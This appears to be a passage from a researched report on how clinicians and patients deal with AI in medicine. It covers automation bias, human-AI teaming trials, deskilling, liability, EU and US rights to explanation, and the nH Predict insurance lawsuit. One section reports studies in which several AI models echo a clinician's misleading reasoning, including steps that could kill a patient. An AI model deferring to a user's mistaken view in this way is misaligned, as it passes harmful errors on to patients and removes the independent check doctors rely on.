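These physicians were vulnerable despite their training, but the trial included no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether they would have done worse. It also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice was worse than no advice.

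An older experiment found a larger effect among radiologists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast images. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly from an AI. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

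| Radiologists | Correct when the AI's rating was right | Correct when the AI's rating was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), yet when the AI's suggestion was wrong, they were still wrong more often than right. These percentages are a poor guide to clinical practice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, points out that 12 errors in 40 cases is far more than systems in clinical use make, and that the readings had no consequences. The radiologists also never rated the images unaided, so correct suggestions may account for some of the 80%.

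Experience protected readers better in a study of brain aneurysms, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. When the AI wrongly marked a harmless blood vessel as an aneurysm, the share of readings rated unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63.3% among very experienced readers. Each group made only 30 of these readings, so the study could have missed a small effect. But the result makes sense, because an expert can recognise a marked vessel as a normal variant, whereas choosing a category for a whole mammogram leaves more room for doubt.

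An AI can also mislead people by failing to mark something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, where a human backup matters most, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

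Telling professionals to be careful may not be enough. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes experiments on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. A hospital that replaces the software with a confident senior colleague may therefore see similar mistakes.

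### When professionals ignore good advice

Professionals also reject advice that would have helped. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, on up to ten difficult written cases each. Those in the AI group answered first and then saw suggestions from GPT-5. In 178 answers, participants were wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. Participants switched to a right answer in 85 of these, a relative AI reliance (RAIR) of about 48%, and stayed wrong in the other 93.

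Only one of 69 initially right answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. The 69 seem to include answers that GPT-5 agreed with, so this doesn't mean that participants resisted bad advice 99% of the time. But in this trial, participants clearly missed more right answers by relying on GPT-5 too little than by relying on it too much.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a trial with real patients at 16 primary care facilities in Kenya. The clinicians were clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often work without a doctor to consult. An LLM in the record system checked their notes as they worked and raised a red alert for anything it classed as wrong or harmful. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated 91.8% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate.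 The officers followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the officers' response justified in only 28.4% of cases.

The experts had time to think about each case, and an officer may have had a reason that wasn't in the notes, such as a drug being out of stock. Still, the AI's advice was usually sound, and much of its possible benefit depended on whether busy people acted on it.

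### When the pair does better than either alone

Three trials compared physicians alone, physicians with an LLM and the LLM alone on written cases.

| Trial | AI model | Physicians alone | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | GPT-4 with custom instructions | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

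The first two rows show scores for diagnostic reasoning, and the third shows how often the right diagnosis was among the top three. In all three trials, the AI alone scored higher than physicians who had its help, although the difference in the second trial could be due to chance.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US physicians six cases to diagnose, with or without ChatGPT (GPT-4). Those with ChatGPT scored two points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. GPT-4 scored much higher on its own, and one possible reason is that the researchers had refined its prompt beforehand, while the physicians had to write their own.

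*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same six cases with 70 physicians, but gave GPT-4 detailed instructions. GPT-4 analysed each case, compared its answer with the physician's, and criticised both. Everett and colleagues credit this design for the improvement, which is plausible because GPT-4 alone did about as well as in the earlier trial. But no group in the new trial used ordinary ChatGPT, and its physicians had more experience with such tools. Only 8% had never used one, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. The 75% figure for physicians alone comes from the first answers of physicians who then saw the AI's answers, so some of their improvement may come from taking a second look.

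Later randomized trials of open-ended diagnosis have been more favourable to LLM use than the trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez counts as the only one. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians in Pakistan who had been trained to use LLMs scored 71.4% with an LLM and 42.6% without one, although the LLM alone scored 11.5 points higher than those who used it. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Consilium* that meta-analyses published this year also find that clinicians usually do better with an LLM than without one, but the size of the benefit varies widely and publication bias is a concern.

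The pattern isn't limited to medicine. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* notes that they still did better than people alone in 85% of the studies. The combination tended to outperform people alone when people were better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is partly because someone who is better at the task can often recognise the AI's mistakes, while someone who is worse will often "correct" answers that were right.

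A professional can add most when she has information the AI lacks. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the AMIE system that used the records of 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease. AMIE, which ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, received only written test reports, while the nine general cardiologists could also look at the original scans and heart tracings. Each patient was assessed by one cardiologist with AMIE's help and by another without it. Specialists then compared the two assessments without knowing which was which.

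The specialists preferred the assisted assessment for 46.7% of patients and the unassisted one for 32.7%. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of assisted assessments and 24.3% of unassisted ones. Important content was missing from 17.8% and 37.4%, respectively. In one case, AMIE did not have the dates of two measurements of how well a heart was pumping, and it reported that they conflicted and that one must be wrong. A cardiologist checked the chart and found that both were right, because the patient had been treated between the two tests.

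That is a good example of how a pair can work, but it relied on specialists' opinions of old cases rather than patients' health. The Kenyan trial measured health in 9,691 patients. Within two weeks, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the LLM and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between officers and facilities, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the LLM, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Expert reviewers were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate in notes written with the LLM. Better notes may eventually improve patients' health, but this trial didn't establish that they did.

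### Four ways to divide the work

A hospital can decide how to divide work between its doctors and its software, even though it can't quickly change how good either is. Each arrangement catches some errors and makes others more likely.

| Arrangement | Errors it can catch | Errors it invites |
|---|---|---|
| The professional commits to a view first | Her own oversights, and AI errors that conflict with what she found | She defends her first view, or passes her mistake on to the AI |
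| The AI answers first | Diagnoses she wouldn't have considered | She starts from its mistake, or overlooks what it left out |
| The AI sorts cases | Urgent cases waiting in a queue | A case it wrongly ranks as low risk waits longer or gets less scrutiny |
| The AI decides alone within a set range | Mistakes from tiredness, and needless overruling | Nobody sees its misses, or it handles cases outside its range |

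**The professional forms her own opinion before seeing the AI's.** She then has an independent judgment to compare with it. Doraiswamy and Benioff recommend this in an essay for *TIME*, after a Duke University team tested software that looks for swelling and small bleeds on the brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease. The software helped expert radiologists find more of these spots, but it also often flagged harmless blurs. A radiologist who has already read the scan carefully is less likely to mistake a blur for a bleed because the software flagged it.

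The main drawback of seeing the AI's opinion second is that people tend to stick with their first answer, as many of the kidney specialists did. But in the trial by Everett and colleagues, seeing the AI's opinion second improved scores for the final diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and lowered them in 8%.

**The AI answers first.** Physicians who saw GPT-4's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it second (95% interval, 1 to 16), but their overall scores weren't significantly different. They took about a minute less per case, although that could be chance. The trial doesn't show which order is safer, because GPT-4 did well on these cases and starting from a good answer helps. There were no planted errors to test what happens when the first answer is bad.

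For that reason, the best order depends on which mistake a hospital most wants to avoid. An early list of possible diagnoses from the AI could be useful if the main concern is overlooking a rare disease, but it makes more sense for the surgeon to form her own view first if the concern is a false alarm that leads to surgery.

**The AI sorts cases.** Sorting is safest when it changes only the order in which people review cases. Sánchez describes a trial at four stroke centres in which software detected blocked arteries on brain scans and alerted the team. Treatment to remove the clot started about 11 minutes sooner. If the software missed a blockage, someone would still read the scan, though perhaps later. Sorting that reduces the number of readers, as in the MASAI mammography trial, saves more work but relies more heavily on the AI's low-risk scores. The eye-tracking study suggests that radiologists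 may also look less carefully at images the AI didn't mark.

**The AI decides alone.** Software that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic damage can give a result without a specialist reading the image. In a trial of 900 people with diabetes, also described by Sánchez, one such system had 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity, so it missed about one in eight people with such damage. That miss rate would be unacceptable for heart attacks, but it may be acceptable where the disease progresses slowly and people return for regular screening, particularly if the alternative is no screening at all.

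### How a doctor's opinion steers the AI

When a doctor tells an AI her opinion before asking for its view, it may repeat hers. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases from their trial, in which the AI had been instructed to analyse each case independently. The AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's suggestions in 48% of cases when it had seen them first, and in 3% when it had answered first.

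*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured how a clinician's opinion affects an AI's accuracy. The researchers gave 61 published cases to eight AI models in 21 configurations, first with no opinion and then with a clinician's written reasoning. In one version, the clinician was an expert whose list of diagnoses included the right one. In the other, the clinician left out the right diagnosis and proposed steps that an inexperienced person might plausibly take.

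On average, the AI's list included the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often with the expert's reasoning and 5.4 points less often with the misleading reasoning. The gain overstates how much the models' own diagnostic reasoning improved, because a model could achieve it by copying the expert's list. The loss varied greatly between models. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting lost none.

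The models also repeated dangerous suggestions. Clinicians had graded each misleading step by how much harm it could do. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the steps that could have led to a patient's death, compared with 25.9% for GPT-5 and 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, both at their highest reasoning settings. The clinician's opinion doesn't explain all of this repetition, since a model may propose the same step unprompted. GPT-4o's overlap with the harmful steps rose by 34.2 points after it saw them, while Gemini 3 Pro's rose by at most half a point.

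Lopez and colleagues tested two remedies. The first was to run the same case 20 times and keep only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. On average, the models then repeated 5.3% of potentially fatal suggestions, down from 32.1%. The second was to tell the model that the clinician was unsure, which a doctor can do by typing one sentence. In the three models they tried this on, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, it recovered the accuracy lost to misleading opinions and kept the benefit of expert ones. These were simulations without real doctors, and hospitals may now use other models.

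A doctor can get a more independent opinion from an AI by writing down her own diagnosis where the AI can't see it, giving the AI only the facts of the case, and comparing the two answers. If they differ, she can share her reasoning and ask for the strongest evidence against it. She should still check which facts she included, because someone convinced that a patient has pneumonia may describe the cough in detail and leave out a swollen leg, which can point to a blood clot.

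### Loss of skill

A doctor can catch an AI's mistakes only while she can still do the task herself. The best-known evidence that this ability may fade is a 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez examines in detail. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Nineteen experienced doctors at four centres began using AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but the researchers looked only at procedures done without it. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%).

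Sánchez accepts the fall as an early warning but not as proof of lost skill. As in any before-and-after comparison, the patients, the season or something else at the centres could have changed. Three months is also too short to show whether the effect lasts. Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may only have become less attentive on days without it, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of ability.

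Using AI could still be worthwhile even if the fall is real. In two randomized trials that Sánchez reviews, the same kind of AI raised adenoma detection by about 9 and 14 percentage points while it was on. If AI raises detection by 9 points when on and lowers it by 6 when off, patients as a group benefit as long as doctors use it in more than 40% of procedures. This estimate combines figures from different studies and assumes that doctors' performance with AI doesn't decline as well. Patients who have a colonoscopy while the system is down would still face the lower detection rate.

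Trainees may never learn the skills that experienced professionals risk losing. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* looked at why radiology residents changed their readings or confidence after seeing an AI's reading. Sometimes the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, which could help them learn. But when only their confidence changed, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than themselves. A resident who becomes more confident without looking at the image again has probably learned little from the AI.

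A hospital can have its staff do some cases without AI, record the results, and compare them over time. Sánchez proposes testing such audits as a safety measure, along with tracking how often staff overrule the AI. It seems sensible to require residents to do a reading without AI first, even if it takes longer.

### Time pressure

Physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues spent more than ten minutes on each case, with no patients present or waiting. Many clinics allow less time than that for a whole appointment. Using an LLM well can also take extra time. Bokov and colleagues describe a trial in which GPT-4 improved physicians' decisions about managing patients but slowed the physicians down.

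Other systems save time. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI cut the average time for double-reading a mammogram from 21 to 13 seconds. Specificity rose by 28%, but sensitivity fell by 7%, in a set of images with far more cancers than usual. The time saved would be about 13 minutes per 100 mammograms, which a hospital could use to read about 60 more or to let radiologists spend longer on the images where they and the AI disagree. A hospital that buys AI to increase its caseload shouldn't also assume that staff will have time to check every answer.

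A doctor who has only two minutes to check an AI's answers should check the ones where a mistake would do the most harm. If a patient has a tight chest and the AI says it is "probably not an emergency", she should check that judgment herself, even if she then accepts the AI's summary of his old knee injury without opening the original letter.

### Liability

A doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following an AI's wrong advice, or for disregarding available information after rejecting its correct advice. Courts usually judge negligence by whether a doctor departed from customary practice, as Sánchez explains, and there is no settled custom for using AI yet.

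In a September opinion article cited by Sánchez, Sokol reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

The threat of blame could improve how professionals rely on AI or distort it. Dratsch told RSNA that making people feel accountable for their own decisions can reduce automation bias. But if a doctor expects to be questioned only when she overrules the software, agreeing with it becomes safer for her, even when she has doubts. A hospital can reduce that pressure by asking for a short reason whenever a serious decision depends on the AI's answer, including when she follows it. Sokol recommends giving a reason other than the system's output. "No fever, normal blood test, pain reproduced by pressing on the chest" would protect the patient and the doctor better than "AI low risk".

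### Whether some tasks should go to the AI alone

If an AI does better alone than with a doctor, requiring the doctor's approval may harm patients. In the kidney trial, GPT-5 included the right diagnosis among its top three about 20 percentage points more often than the specialists who had its help. If that gap held in clinics, about one patient in five would lose a correct suggestion because a doctor had the final say. LLMs have also outperformed physicians on real emergency department cases, according to *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts*. Doctors could close part of the gap by deferring more often, but a doctor who always defers adds only cost and delay, and her signature makes the answer look more thoroughly checked than it is. A joint statement by five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring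 AI Tools in Radiology*, acknowledges that recent studies cast doubt on whether people and AI will catch each other's errors.

Opponents reply that the AI's high scores come from cases that people had already prepared for it. In a clinic, an AI working alone would have nobody to tell it that a patient had been treated between two scans. *Beyond autonomy*, which argues for AI as a teammate, similarly notes that AMIE's early success against doctors came in text conversations, without real patients or responsibility for the outcome. Bentegeac and colleagues also say their results can't justify replacing clinicians.

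The AI's mistakes may also be worse, even if there are fewer of them. A doctor who is wrong about the cause of chest pain might still keep the patient in overnight because he looks ill, and an average score for diagnosis doesn't measure that decision. If a hospital removes the doctor, it also loses her disagreements with the software, which help it notice when the software has started to fail. Patients may also want a person who can answer for the decision.

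The argument for using AI alone is strongest for narrow, clearly defined tasks, such as screening photographs for diabetic eye damage, where the software can send unclear images to a specialist and the hospital can re-read a sample of the images the software cleared. The argument is much weaker for open-ended diagnosis, because deciding what to ask and examine is a large part of the work, and the trials on written cases did not test it. Mammogram screening falls between the two, since the MASAI trial kept at least one radiologist on every image.

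A fair test would randomly assign real patients to the AI alone, a professional alone, or both together, and count cases of serious harm. In general medicine, the test would have to be very large. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions in Kenyan primary care would take more than 100,000 patients, over ten times as many as they enrolled.

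## People affected by decisions made with AI

The woman who filled in her clinic's online form never saw the software's answer that led to her nine-day wait, so she could neither follow nor reject it. Advice to match trust to a system's capability assumes that people know a system is involved, have some evidence of how well it works and can decline to use it. She didn't know about the software, and even if she had known that it misses one emergency in five, she couldn't have opted out that evening.

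She can, however, judge the clinic that chose the software and acts on its output.

| What to judge | Good sign | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The clinic explains which decisions involve AI and what the AI does | Patients learn about it from a newspaper |
| Testing | Staff can say how many urgent requests the software missed | Staff can only name the supplier |
| Reasons | The explanation mentions facts about her | "Your request did not meet our criteria" |
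| Correction | After finding a mistake, staff reopen similar cases | Staff fix only the cases of people who complain |
| Cost | The clinic pays for its mistakes | Patients pay, in money or in delay |

The last row matters because an institution that loses nothing from its mistakes has little reason to look for them. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that many older Americans choose in place of the government's own Medicare insurance. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these plans' refusals to approve care in advance that year, and that 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part. If an insurer wrongly refused 1,000 requests worth $5,000 each, at those rates it would end up paying for about 93 of them and keep about $4.5 million that it owed. It would keep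 less if patients appeal wrong refusals more often than right ones, but it would still save money on the wrong refusals that no one appealed.

A 2024 federal rule lets outsiders check a little of this by requiring US insurers to publish how often they approve and deny such requests. MedCity News' *KFF* (2026) reports that 14 large insurers denied 12% of standard requests in Medicare Advantage last year, 14% in Medicaid plans for people on low incomes and 18% in public marketplace plans. These rates don't show how many denials were wrong or whether AI was involved.

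### What patients want to be told

In a Pew survey described by Flux Magazine, 72% of US adults thought it very or extremely important for healthcare providers to tell patients when they use AI. More than half said they had little or no say in whether providers use it in their care, and only about one in five were comfortable with the say they had.

Doctors who tell patients that they use AI may lose some of their patients' trust. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 US adults advertisements for a family doctor. People rated the doctor as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic if the advertisement mentioned AI, even if the doctor used it only for administration.

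How AI is used during an appointment also seems to matter. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to imagine having an ultrasound scan for a blood clot and to watch a technician perform it. The technician worked without AI, asked an AI for help, or had an AI monitoring the whole scan. Participants rated the technician's expertise highest when the AI monitored automatically. When the technician made a mistake, participants thought less of the technician even though the AI's guidance corrected it. Their trust in the AI hardly changed.

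*AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes an experiment in which 135 US adults had a short online therapy session with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor, and could then get a second opinion from an AI assistant. Participants found the doctor's recommendation more credible when the assistant agreed. When it disagreed, they thought the medical question was more uncertain and the doctor was lazier. Both effects appeared only when Dr. Alex seemed human-like. Discussing everyday stress with a chatbot is very different from seeing a cardiologist, so the size of these effects in a real clinic is unknown.

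These reactions could make doctors look more credible if they mention the AI only when it agrees with them, even though patients get more useful information from doctors who also admit to disagreements. One of the researchers, S. Shyam Sundar, suggests that doctors explain why the AI might disagree, for example because its data came mostly from white, Western patients. A patient can also ask whether the doctor reached her own view before she saw the AI's.

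### Finding out whether AI was used

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides the strongest general rights. Under Article 15, the woman can ask the clinic whether it made an automated decision about her, and the clinic normally has a month to reply. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by national or EU law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on health data.

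The word "solely" is the main limit. The clinic could say that a receptionist booked the appointment, so a person made the decision. The EU Court of Justice made that defence harder in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a low score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision. But the bank couldn't explain the score, so unless SCHUFA had to, the woman would get no explanation. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the party receiving it "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a clinic's label might count as a decision if the receptionist almost always follows it. But the ruling was about credit, and a court would have to settle the point.

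An organization can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by adding a token human reviewer. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts for suspected fraud had been little more than symbolic.

The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, warns that a company could then call automation "necessary" merely because it had designed its service that way. She works for the campaign group EDRi, which opposes the change. An early draft from the member states dropped the proposed change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The member states agreed their position on the whole package on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize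 negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Until any changes take effect, the existing Article 22 applies.

The United States has no general federal equivalent. A patient there can still ask the insurer or clinic, "Did any software score, sort or make a recommendation about my request, and what information did the person who made the decision see?" The second part matters more, because "a clinician reviewed your case" could mean that the clinician read the whole file or only a score.

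### Getting the reasons

The Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court decided that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula wouldn't be enough, but explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be acceptable.

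For the woman with the online form, that could mean learning that the software would have marked her request as urgent if she had said the pain began suddenly. This is more useful to her than a description of the model, because she then knows what to check. A company that wants to keep its method secret has to give the disputed information to a court or the data protection authority, which then weighs the company's interests against hers. Getting an answer this way may take years.

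Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people another right to an explanation, even if a person made the final decision. They can ask whoever used the AI to explain what role it played and the main elements of the decision. But the right covers only the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and only decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person believes harmed their health, safety or basic rights. Annex III includes public authorities' decisions about eligibility for benefits and healthcare, the pricing of health insurance, and the triage of emergency patients, but insurers' decisions on individual claims aren't listed. Article 86 also doesn't cover diagnostic software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. It is arguable whether a clinic's appointment form counts as emergency triage.

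Article 86's start date is also unclear. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July, moved the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay applies to Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, which include the duty to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its original date of 2 August 2026 may still stand. But the delayed sections also contain the test for whether a system is high-risk, so an organisation could argue that Article 86 has no effect until that test applies. Anyone who needs an explanation before December 2027 would be safer asking for it under the GDPR as well.

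### Correcting the data

Sometimes a decision is wrong because it was based on incorrect information. Article 16 of the GDPR lets people correct inaccurate personal data and add missing data. In the US, patients can ask a provider or health plan to amend their records. The provider or plan normally has 60 days to respond and can refuse if it considers the record accurate.

Neither right helps much if every fact is correct but the prediction is wrong. If the software had correctly recorded the woman's age and symptoms but underestimated her risk, she would have to challenge the decision instead of the data.

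Insurers may also overlook evidence they already have. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), reviewed a random sample of Medicare Advantage denials from June 2019. It found that one common cause of wrong denials was insurers saying a request lacked documents when the patient's existing records were sufficient. A patient who gets such a denial should ask the insurer for a list of the documents it had and compare the list with her medical record.

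### Reaching someone who can change the decision

When a company relies on a contract or consent to make a solely automated decision, Article 22 of the GDPR entitles the person to have a human intervene, to give their side and to contest the result. European data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines add that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If a national law authorises the automated decision, as it may for taxes or benefits, that law must include its own suitable safeguards.

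California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional can make that decision. An insurer's AI tool must also base its output on the patient's own history and circumstances, not solely on data about a group.

California's law has large gaps. Insurers must describe their use of AI in written policies, but they don't have to tell a patient that it played a part in her case. Federal law largely keeps states from regulating Medicare Advantage and plans that employers fund themselves, and these employer plans cover most Americans who get insurance through their jobs. A physician who approves the software's suggestion in a few seconds may satisfy the wording of the law without giving the patient a real review.

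Many of these rights are also too slow for urgent medical decisions. The woman's appointment is in nine days, but the clinic has a month to answer her GDPR request. If she is worried tonight, she should phone the clinic or an out-of-hours line, describe her symptoms again and ask a person to assess them, without mentioning AI. She can ask for the explanation later.

Some appeal routes are fast enough to be useful. A Medicare Advantage plan that intends to stop paying for a stay in a nursing facility must normally give at least two days' notice. The patient can then ask an outside reviewer for a fast decision, but must normally do so by noon on the day before coverage ends. A family that first tries to find out whether an algorithm was used could miss that deadline, so it is safer to appeal first.

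### The nH Predict lawsuit

The best-known dispute about AI in health insurance concerns this kind of stay. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. His estate and other patients sued the insurer's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, in November 2023.

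They allege that UnitedHealthcare used a tool called nH Predict to deny care in place of doctors. The tool, from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, compares a patient with about six million others to estimate how many days of care the patient will need. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts that the news site STAT, citing internal documents, reported that managers set staff a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days. For a 20-day stay, 1% is about five hours. If the goal applied to each patient, it left staff almost no room for judgment, but if it was an average, they could still have gone well over for some patients and under for others.

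UnitedHealthcare denies the allegations. It says medical directors make all coverage decisions, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports that a company spokesperson said the tool only helps staff tell families and providers what care a patient may need.

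In February 2025 a federal judge ruled that federal law blocked most of the claims, but he let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, because UnitedHealthcare's coverage documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The case therefore depends on whether the company kept that promise, not on whether nH Predict is accurate. Anyone with a similar dispute should keep their plan's documents and check who is supposed to make the decisions.

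The plaintiffs needed more than two years and a court order to get information that patients could not have obtained by asking. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued by a magistrate judge in March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also disclose how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool and what savings it expected from buying naviHealth. It does not have to disclose the tool's data, rules or source code.

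The public evidence doesn't settle whether the tool caused wrongful denials. The order cites a Senate report which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That fits the allegation, but the company introduced the contractor and the tool together, so either could be responsible. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that naviHealth also denied 73% of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68% for inpatient rehabilitation facilities. The magistrate judge accepted the company's evidence that it doesn't use nH Predict for either type of facility, so naviHealth can evidently deny a great deal of care without the tool.

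No court has decided whether nH Predict made any coverage decisions. Under the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a wider class of patients, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that in August the two sides were still arguing about whether UnitedHealth could add a defence against the claim that members had overpaid for their insurance. In a separate suit over alleged automated denials by Cigna, another insurer, the plaintiffs asked on 30 October to represent 3 million members, according to Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026).

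### Why reversals don't reveal the error rate

People often repeat the claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". It comes from the lawsuit, which alleges that about 90% of the denials that patients appealed ended in a reversal. But the lawsuit also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The error rate among all denials depends mostly on the other 99.8%:

error rate = share appealed × error rate among appealed denials + share not appealed × error rate among the rest

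Nobody can work out the last term from appeals alone. The table shows the lowest and highest error rates compatible with three sets of figures, assuming that insurers reversed all the wrong denials that were appealed and none of the correct ones.

| Denials | Appealed | Reversed on appeal | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict, as the lawsuit alleges | 0.2% | 90% | 0.2% | over 99.9% |
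| Admission to nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |
| All Medicare Advantage prior authorization, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% | 98% |

The middle row comes from HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). The reversal rate for naviHealth's denials was 97%. These figures can't confirm the 90% because they cover patients whose admission insurers refused to authorize, while the lawsuit is about stays that the insurer cut short.

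Appealed denials are probably wrong more often than the rest, because patients and doctors are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. A reversal also doesn't always mean the first decision was a mistake. The doctor may have sent in a missing document, or the insurer may have decided that fighting over a few days of care wasn't worth the expense. Reversal rates vary a lot by type of care. The American Hospital Association reports that insurers reversed 43% of appealed denials for inpatient rehabilitation facilities, with rates ranging from 14% to 86%.

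Estimating the error rate requires reviewing a random sample of denials, whether or not anyone appealed them. HHS OIG did this with 250 prior authorization denials issued in June 2019 by 15 of the largest insurers. It estimated that 13% of such denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules and so probably should have been approved. In the same year, insurers reversed about 80% of appealed denials, according to KFF. The two sources don't cover exactly the same insurers and dates, but that can hardly explain such a large difference.

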